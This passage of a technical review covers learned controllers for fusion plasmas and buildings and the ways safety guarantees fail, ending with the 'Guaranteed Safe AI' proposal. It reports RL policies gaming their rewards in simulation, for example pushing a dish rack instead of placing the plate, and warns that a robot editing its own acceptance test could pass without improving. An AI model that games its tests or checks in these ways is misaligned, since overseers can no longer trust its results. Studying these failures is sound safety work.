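| Suppressing waves driven by fast particles | Recorded temperature signals | A proportional rule changes the beam power | About 5 ms |
| Control of density and rotation profiles | Recorded shots | Predictive control with a learned linear model | 20 ms |

Only one of the five experiments used a physics-based simulator for training. The other four models learned from recorded data, although some of their inputs come from physical calculations, such as a real-time reconstruction of the magnetic field. This continues an earlier approach at Princeton, where a tearing-mode controller learned from past experiments instead of physics-based models (Princeton Engineering, 2024).

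Conventional controllers react to a tearing instability after it has begun, when suppressing it can reduce the plasma's performance. In the tearing-mode experiment, the learned model gives about 200 milliseconds' warning. When the estimated risk rises above 10%, one microwave beam switches to where the instability would form. A second follows at 20%, and more follow at higher thresholds. An engineer can read and change these rules, even though the risk estimate comes from a neural network.

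PACMAN's safety measures don't depend on the learned models being right:

- The software checks the measurements for errors, such as a temperature below zero or an outdated time stamp. If an essential input is missing, the controller sends no command.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, neither command goes through, and the operators receive a warning.
- Fixed minimum and maximum values limit every command. Many of the machine's lower-level systems have limits of their own.

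These measures protect the hardware from extreme commands, but they do not keep the plasma in a safe set of states. In the braking-car example, a limit on brake pressure would likewise not stop the car from braking too late. A safety filter would also have to predict what the plasma does next.

Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a bad one, and suggest that a later version could start a controlled ramp-down instead. They also rule out using PACMAN against vertical displacement events, which can develop in less than a millisecond. They present the five experiments as demonstrations and give no failure rates.

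According to gHale, installing the first model took months, and installing the second took a couple of days. Faster installation lets researchers retrain a model between experiments, but every new version needs new evidence that it is safe.

### RL4F: a benchmark without the machine

Researchers cannot test every new algorithm on a tokamak, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker et al., 2026) turns a learned model of DIII-D into a public benchmark called RL4F. The benchmark uses the same type of 25-network model as the rotation study. Given the commands from 5,882 real shots, the model predicts the plasma's response, producing 945,828 time steps of artificial data. Algorithms train on the artificial data for 5,282 of these shots and are then tested in the same model on 300 of the others.

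The paper's first version, from June 2026, had four tasks. Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), a report from December, describes six tasks and says that NeurIPS 2026 has accepted the work. No single method was best on every task, but the best method on each one first learned its own model of the plasma and then trained a policy on that model. The RAMBO algorithm, for example, had the lowest error for rotation, but its error for density was about 2.3 times that of the best method.

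The benchmark may favour such model-based methods. Their models have the same network architecture as the model that generated the data, so they can reproduce that model more closely than they could reproduce a real plasma. The tests also use the average prediction of the 25 networks, which removes much of the randomness. RL4F measures how closely a policy follows its target, not how often it would cause a disruption, so a high score identifies a promising candidate for the machine but is not evidence that the policy is safe.

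### Savings in heated and cooled buildings

A poor heating controller is much less dangerous than a plasma disruption, but occupants notice when it breaks its temperature limits. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on 206 tests in real buildings, of which 183 used predictive control and 23 used reinforcement learning. The review found 2,892 papers on these methods, but only 4% were field studies, and most of the rest were simulation work.

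They judged that 71% of the field studies used protocols that could make the estimated savings unreliable. Three choices matter most:

- The baseline. Some studies compare the measured energy use with a simulation of the old controller. An error in that simulation then looks like a saving or a loss. The review recommends a measured baseline from the same building.
- The controlled area. Suppose a cooler room needs 950 W of heat instead of 1,000 W, but 150 W of this now comes through the walls from neighbouring rooms. Its own heater uses 800 W, an apparent saving of 20%, while the building as a whole saves only 5% of the original 1,000 W. The title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states the general result.
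- The duration. The review recommends at least a week and preferably a month or more, because a few days cover only a small range of weather.

Among the studies with reliable protocols, the average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues weighted each test by its length, so a 3-day test that saves 40% and a 30-day test that saves 10% would average 12.7% rather than 25%. *From theory to practice* (Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues, 2025), which reviews only predictive control, reports an average cost saving of 25% and an average test length of 41 days. The reviews cover different sets of studies, so the stricter selection may explain only part of the difference.

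Reinforcement learning has also controlled commercial cooling plants. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites.

### One house, two controllers

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, compared the two methods in an occupied house in Indiana. Each controlled the heat pump for a month in cold weather. Both used the same physical model,

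C dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q,

where T is the indoor air temperature, T_m the temperature of the walls and other heavy materials, T_out the outdoor temperature, and Q the heat from the heat pump, the sun and other sources. C measures how much heat the house stores, and R_m and R_out how strongly it resists heat flow. With R_out = 5 °C per kilowatt, for example, a house at 20 °C loses 4 kW when it is freezing outside.

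For predictive control, engineers fitted this model's parameters in several steps, trained a separate algorithm to predict heat from sunlight and other sources, and then left the model fixed. The reinforcement-learning controller instead fitted all the parameters together by imitating past operation, and updated them every night.

| | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | 18.1% | 20.9% |
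| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–30.9% | 2.6–38.3% |
| Reports of discomfort | Comfort judged acceptable | Three |
| Estimated work for a new house | About 9 days | About 6 days |

The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial cannot show which method saves more. The reinforcement-learning controller also kept the house cooler, which would account for some of its saving. One complaint came during its first adaptation period and two midway through the month. Both controllers weighed discomfort against energy use rather than treating indoor temperature as a hard limit, although predictive control regularly adjusted the weighting to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%.

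The baseline was a constant thermostat setting, while both controllers aimed for 20 °C by day and 18 °C between midnight and 6 a.m. An ordinary timer might therefore have achieved part of the saving.

### Trials of a physically consistent network

Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in homes, with only 43 days of testing between them. Three of the policies came from a simulator:

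| Trial | Training simulator | Days | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville, US, 2020 | Thermal circuit | 5 | 11–21% of cost, against a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | Recurrent neural network | 5 | 27% of energy, against a measured baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | Physically consistent neural network | 30 | 26–32% of energy, against a measured baseline |

The structure of a physically consistent network prevents certain impossible predictions, such as a room getting colder because the heating is on. Without this structure, a policy could learn to exploit such an error, just as it could exploit a pendulum model that creates energy from nothing. The 2025 trial reported savings with no loss of comfort.

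The two Swiss trials come closest to comparing training with and without physics, since they used the same research building and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their savings were similar, but the earlier trial controlled underfloor heating together with a simulated electric car, while the later one controlled ceiling panels. The longer trial provides better evidence that its policy works, but it does not show that the physical structure is the reason.

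### What uncontrolled records cannot show

Researchers who test a new controller in a building cannot measure how much energy the old one would have used in the same weeks. They can correct for the weather, as Mulayim and colleagues did, but visitors, holidays and open windows also change the demand for heat. Switching between the controllers in random order would spread these effects more evenly, but each period must be long because heat stored in the walls carries over from one period to the next.

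Records of this kind cannot isolate the value of physics either. In the Indiana house, both controllers used the same thermal equation, so comparing them does not show how a controller without it would have performed. A direct test would run two policies in the same building, one trained on a physically consistent network and the other on an ordinary network fitted to the same data.

A controller may also fail in the field for reasons that have little to do with its model. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of controllers in a commercial test building where failures often came from faulty communication between programs, not from the control algorithms. Faults in the microwave and beam systems also affected the DIII-D rotation experiment.

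Complaints and average comfort scores do not measure the probability of a violation. If a controller made 720 hourly decisions in a month and the temperature always stayed within its limits, the hourly violation rate would be below 0.42% with 95% confidence, provided the hours were independent. But the hours of a cold spell share the same weather and stored heat, so a month with two cold spells is closer to two tests in severe weather than to 720.

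## How guarantees fail: counterexamples and documented cases

A safety theorem shows that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold. When an assumption is false, the theorem remains correct, but the machine can crash. Assumptions can fail in several ways, and engineers have at least a partial remedy for each.

### An error that every simulator shares

Suppose a designer trains the braking car's policy on simulated roads with friction coefficients between 0.7 and 0.9. From 10 m/s, the car stops within 7.3 m on all of them, so a policy that brakes 8 m from the wall passes every simulated test. The same policy crashes on the wet road, where the coefficient is 0.5.

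Disagreement among the simulators does not reveal this. After 10 milliseconds of full braking, their predicted speeds have a standard deviation of 0.006 m/s, but on the wet road their average prediction is off by 0.029 m/s, about five times as much. Drawing more simulators from the same range only gives a more precise estimate of the spread.

As and colleagues construct a case in which even a tiny error shared by all the simulators makes the trained policy exceed its safety budget. The policy chooses once between two actions. Either action can lead to a costly state, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. In one example, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator, and the second with probability 0.50. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. With γ = 0.99, the first action has an expected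 cost of 54.45 in simulation, which is exactly the budget, and 59.4 in reality. Training selects this action because it meets the budget in simulation and earns more reward than the second.

SPiDR's penalty for disagreement hardly helps here. It depends on the variance of the sampled next states, which is 0.2475 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, so the safer action gets the slightly larger penalty. If the penalty weight λ is below 19.8, the trained policy still sometimes takes the first action and exceeds the real budget. If λ is above 19.8, no policy meets the budget in training. Only λ = 19.8 works, and the simulators contain no information that identifies this value.

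Disagreement among simulators learned from data can also fail to reveal a change in physics. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied three networks that predict what a camera will see as a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers made the floor slippery partway through 200 runs. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, went off in only 2% of the slippery runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

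Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the networks' inputs, which include the speed of the robot's pusher but not how the block responded to earlier pushes. A change in friction therefore does not make the networks' predictions disagree, so they do not expect a more varied ensemble to help. *Position* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simpler setting, where every network in an ensemble had the same bias and the estimated uncertainty stayed low.

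Uncertainty estimates become less reliable over long predictions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a learned model of robot motion and found that even an ensemble of independently trained networks was 5.2 times overconfident after 100 steps. Its error bands should have contained the true value about 68% of the time but did so only 15% of the time. *Biased Dreams* (2026) offers one explanation for this overconfidence in certain models that work with compressed images. Their long predictions drift towards familiar situations, where the networks agree, while the real system goes elsewhere.

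The best remedy is to compare each prediction with what happens. On the slippery floor, the discrepancy roughly doubled, which revealed the change. But the robot has to act before it can measure the discrepancy. If the car first detects the wet road when it starts braking 8 m from the wall, it can't stop in time. Briefly testing the brakes 20 m from the wall would reveal the problem early enough, provided the car brakes hard enough. A gentle test at 4 m/s² would miss it, because the tyres grip equally well on both roads at that rate.

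### Optimisation finds the simulator's errors

Training also makes simulator errors more dangerous, because it searches for policies with high simulated scores. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, and each simulated score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The policy with the highest simulated score is overrated by about 3.2 points on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong in this way.

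*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* gives a minimal example with five states. In simulation, the shortest path to the goal passes through a state that the real robot cannot leave. A longer path works in both simulation and reality. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal one step sooner raises the simulated return by 1%, which is enough to make the shorter path optimal in simulation. Further training only makes the policy more certain to choose it.

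The paper also documents the problem on a real robot hand. For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained a base policy on human demonstrations, then improved it in simulation with several methods. The table shows average success rates. Some methods succeeded more often on the real hand than in simulation because the simulated tests were so heavily randomised.

| Method | Restriction during training | Simulation | Real robot |
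|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No further training | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual RL | Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | Actions close to those the base policy can produce | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unrestricted training greatly improved the simulated success rate but more than halved the real one. When screwing in a light bulb, FPO succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but only three of eight real ones. It twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table.

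SCORE, the paper's own method, uses a support constraint. The base policy's action depends on a random input. SCORE freezes the base policy and learns only which inputs to choose, so it can make rare but effective actions common without adding new ones. The version in the table also adds a small correction to each action, so its constraint is not strict. The strict version, without the correction, had a real-world success rate of 79.2%.

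The paper proves that the strict version finds the best real policy within the support, but the proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that recombining the base policy's actions never leads to a situation that cannot occur in reality. The second is that all such policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality. The second assumption can fail in the braking example. If a driver has demonstrated braking at both 8 m and 12 m on dry roads, both actions are in the support. Braking at 8 m ranks higher in a simulator with dry roads, but braking at 12 m ranks higher on a real wet road.

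The constraint also restricts the policy to familiar actions, which are not necessarily safe. Some demonstrations included drops and misses so that the robot could learn to recover from them.

### Small residuals and false safety certificates

As the pendulum example showed, a physics-informed network can have a small equation residual at the training points and still be wrong. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) showed that such networks can fail even on fairly simple equations, such as one for a substance carried along by a fast flow. The researchers blamed the physics term, which makes the loss hard to minimise, and reduced the errors considerably by starting with an easier version of the equation. Andersen and Matsubara instead blame overfitting, which is more worrying for safety because it can't be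 detected from the training loss. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes cases in which the network with the lower residual gives the worse solution.

For a safety function, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An error that makes a safe state look unsafe only makes the controller cautious, but an error in the other direction makes an unsafe state look safe. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation and penalises positive and negative residuals equally.

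In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to collisions. In their simulation, an aircraft flies straight ahead while another pursues it, and a filter takes over when the network labels the current state unsafe. Every run started from a state that a grid calculation had shown to be safe. Without a filter, 17.8% of runs ended in a collision. With a DeepReach filter, 4.6% did, although the network had labelled only 0.22% of unsafe states as safe. One likely reason is that the filter takes over only when the aircraft reaches the edge of the supposed safe set, where most of the wrong labels are.

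The same paper's method, ConDR, penalises dangerous errors more heavily and sets the target residual a margin ε to the safe side of zero. With ε = 0.02, none of its 2,000 runs in the same test ended in a collision. But in a version with six state variables and a pursuer optimised to cause collisions, 7.8% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach.

Labelling more states unsafe does not necessarily prevent collisions. One variant labelled every state unsafe, so it never labelled an unsafe state safe, yet 34.8% of its runs ended in a collision, about twice the rate without a filter. The filter was always in control, but it steered by the slope of a function that contained almost no useful information.

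Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual has the full margin everywhere, the safe set remains valid for model errors that change the equation by up to ε. Consistent with this, collision rates in the simulations stayed about the same until the aircraft's speeds differed from the model by roughly ε, or 2% for ε = 0.02, and then rose. The friction error in the braking example, from 0.8 to 0.5, is much larger, at 37.5%. The residual also did not meet the condition everywhere, since 1% to 3% of sampled states had a residual on the dangerous side of zero and would have failed even with no margin required.

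Checking more sample points cannot close this gap, which *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes as structural. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives regularity conditions under which a small residual does imply a small error.

Other researchers verify whole regions of the state space instead. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) sets out to formally bound the loss at every state and time in the region of interest, because the loss can be much higher in some places than training suggests. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes verifying that a network solves the equation exactly as almost impossible, so it checks simpler conditions that are enough to prove the claimed safe set valid.

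*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) reports a safety function that, before verification, labelled states close to a circular hazard as safe. The verified version excluded them. But when the researchers adjusted an ordinary network until it passed verification, its safe set often became empty, and they had to change the network design to avoid this. All these methods verify a network against the model's equations, so a network can pass even if its braking model uses the wrong friction coefficient.

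### Filters with no safe action left

A run-time filter can choose only actions that the machine can carry out in time. Full braking satisfies the braking car's barrier condition, u ≥ a(1 − kh/v), whenever h, the distance left after an emergency stop, is positive. But the safety proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, that the brakes respond instantly and that h is exact.

Real filters run at intervals. Suppose one runs every 0.1 seconds with k = 20 per second. At 10 m/s, it requires braking only when h is below 0.5 m. If h is 0.51 m at one check, the filter lets the car coast, and the car travels 1 m before the next check. By then h is −0.49 m, and the condition requires about twice the car's maximum braking. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The designer can prevent this by keeping k times the interval at or below 1, which here means k of at most 10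 per second.

Slow actuators need a separate allowance. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full pressure, the car needs about 1.5 m more to stop from 10 m/s. The allowance for measurement errors depends on the car's state. The speedometer error that added 0.65 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s adds 1.3 m at 20 m/s, so a margin adequate in slow tests may be too small at higher speeds.

Two constraints can conflict even if the machine can satisfy each one separately. Suppose a bus with the same brakes must not brake harder than 4 m/s² because its passengers are standing. With k = 1, the barrier condition requires braking of at least 5 m/s² when the bus is travelling at 10 m/s and is 10 m from the wall, so no action satisfies both constraints. Including every limit when calculating the safe set prevents this conflict. With a = 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 m, and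 the filter starts braking early enough.

If the filter still runs out of valid actions, it needs a fallback, and a fallback is safe only in situations its designer considered. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, cite a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. Pulling over is often a sensible response to a fault, but here it injured the pedestrian further.

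### Changes after the test

Most certificates assume that the machine will behave in operation as it did in the test. Suppose the car's friction coefficient starts at 0.8 and falls by 1% a month as its tyres wear. A policy that brakes 8 m from the wall is safe until the coefficient drops below 0.637, which happens in the 23rd month. The car could pass 2,995 test runs when new, drive for almost two years without a crash, and then fail on every run.

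Operators can detect this failure early from the stopping distance, which rises from 6.4 m to 7.2 m in the first year. The crash count stays at zero until the policy fails, so operators should record how close each run came to a violation.

A new policy can invalidate a certificate even if the machine hasn't changed. Suppose a safety function is correct in 99% of the states the old policy visits and wrong in the other 1%, which are late-braking states. If the new policy visits those states 30 times as often, the function is wrong in 30% of the states the new policy visits. Adding a filter can have the same effect, as happened when DeepReach's filter let the aircraft fly up to the edge of the supposed safe set. Engineers can reweight the old test cases for the new policy, as Dejavu does, if the old policy visited the relevant states often enough.

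In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026), a network infers from recent experience during operation what kind of environment the controller is in. The controller starts cautiously and accepts more risk as this estimate becomes more accurate.

Han and Feng tested their method in simulation on a robot avoiding hazards and on a self-driving car in a line of traffic. Policies from ordinary training, domain randomisation and a robust method met the cost limit in training but severely exceeded it in the changed test conditions. Han and Feng's method kept costs below the limit in all the changed conditions tested and earned more reward than SPiDR. But the network learns to recognise environments from simulated examples. If a real change resembles none of them, the network could misclassify it as a familiar environment,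 and the controller might then become less conservative too soon.

Robots that continue to learn need retesting after every update. Zhou and colleagues recommend an independent evaluator with tasks that the robot's learning procedure cannot read, train on or modify. A robot that updates its own acceptance test could learn to pass it without improving. When the evaluator adds new tasks, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, so it must either retest earlier versions or compare all versions on a fixed set of tasks.

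### Hazards missing from the constraint

A policy can satisfy every written constraint and still do harm that its designer forgot to forbid. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* reports two examples of incomplete instructions in its robot-hand trials. In one, the robot had to put a plate in a dish rack, but RialTo's policy learned to push the rack close enough to the target region to count as a success, without putting the plate in the rack. It succeeded in 67.5% of simulated runs and in none of 20 real ones.

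In another task, the robot had to push a ball into a small goal. The reward depended on where the ball ended up, with small penalties for fast joint movements and abrupt changes of action. FPO's policy learned to exploit the simulator's model of contact by hitting the table hard with the hand and trapping the ball. It scored in 91.1% of simulated runs but in 3 of 15 real ones. The reward did not include the force on the table, and a proof that the joints stayed within their speed limits would not have ruled out the blow.

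The same kind of omission can put people at risk. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleges that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A limit on joint angles, like the one in the SPiDR trials, would not prevent such a blow.

The usual remedy is to list possible hazards with people who know the machine and its surroundings, and to extend the list after every incident or near miss. Yang and colleagues add that an error in one part of the system can spread to others, so engineers should examine the parts together. No theorem can prove the list complete, and every new constraint may conflict with an existing one, like the two limits on the bus.

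### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending model-based guarantees to advanced AI in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the braking car, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule against touching the wall, and the verifier would produce the proof about stopping distances.

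The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for a general-purpose AI system. The car needs a formula with one uncertain coefficient, but a system that gives medical advice or writes software affects the world through the decisions of people and institutions, and no comparable equations describe those. Better proof software would not solve this problem, because a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. The safety specification is just as hard to write, because it would have to cover harms that nobody has thought of yet.

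When a guarantee covers a single well-understood task, such as running a power grid, supporters can reasonably reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of outcomes, like the uncertainty set in a robust CMDP. For broader tasks, that range may have to be so wide that no useful policy is safe under all of the outcomes, as happened with the contamination set that allowed arbitrary jumps.

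The results from 2026 suggest that even narrow tasks remain difficult. The largest system Givens and colleagues tested was a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables and known equations. It had too many variables for an exact solution, and their statistical bound covered only 99% of the sampled states. Learned world models could in principle describe situations that have no equations, but those Khan and Šiljak tested did not account for a slippery floor under a single block. Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the 2024 proposal, also co-authored Yang and colleagues' survey of AI systems that act in the physical world. The survey recommends combining safety certification with continuous monitoring after these systems are deployed.
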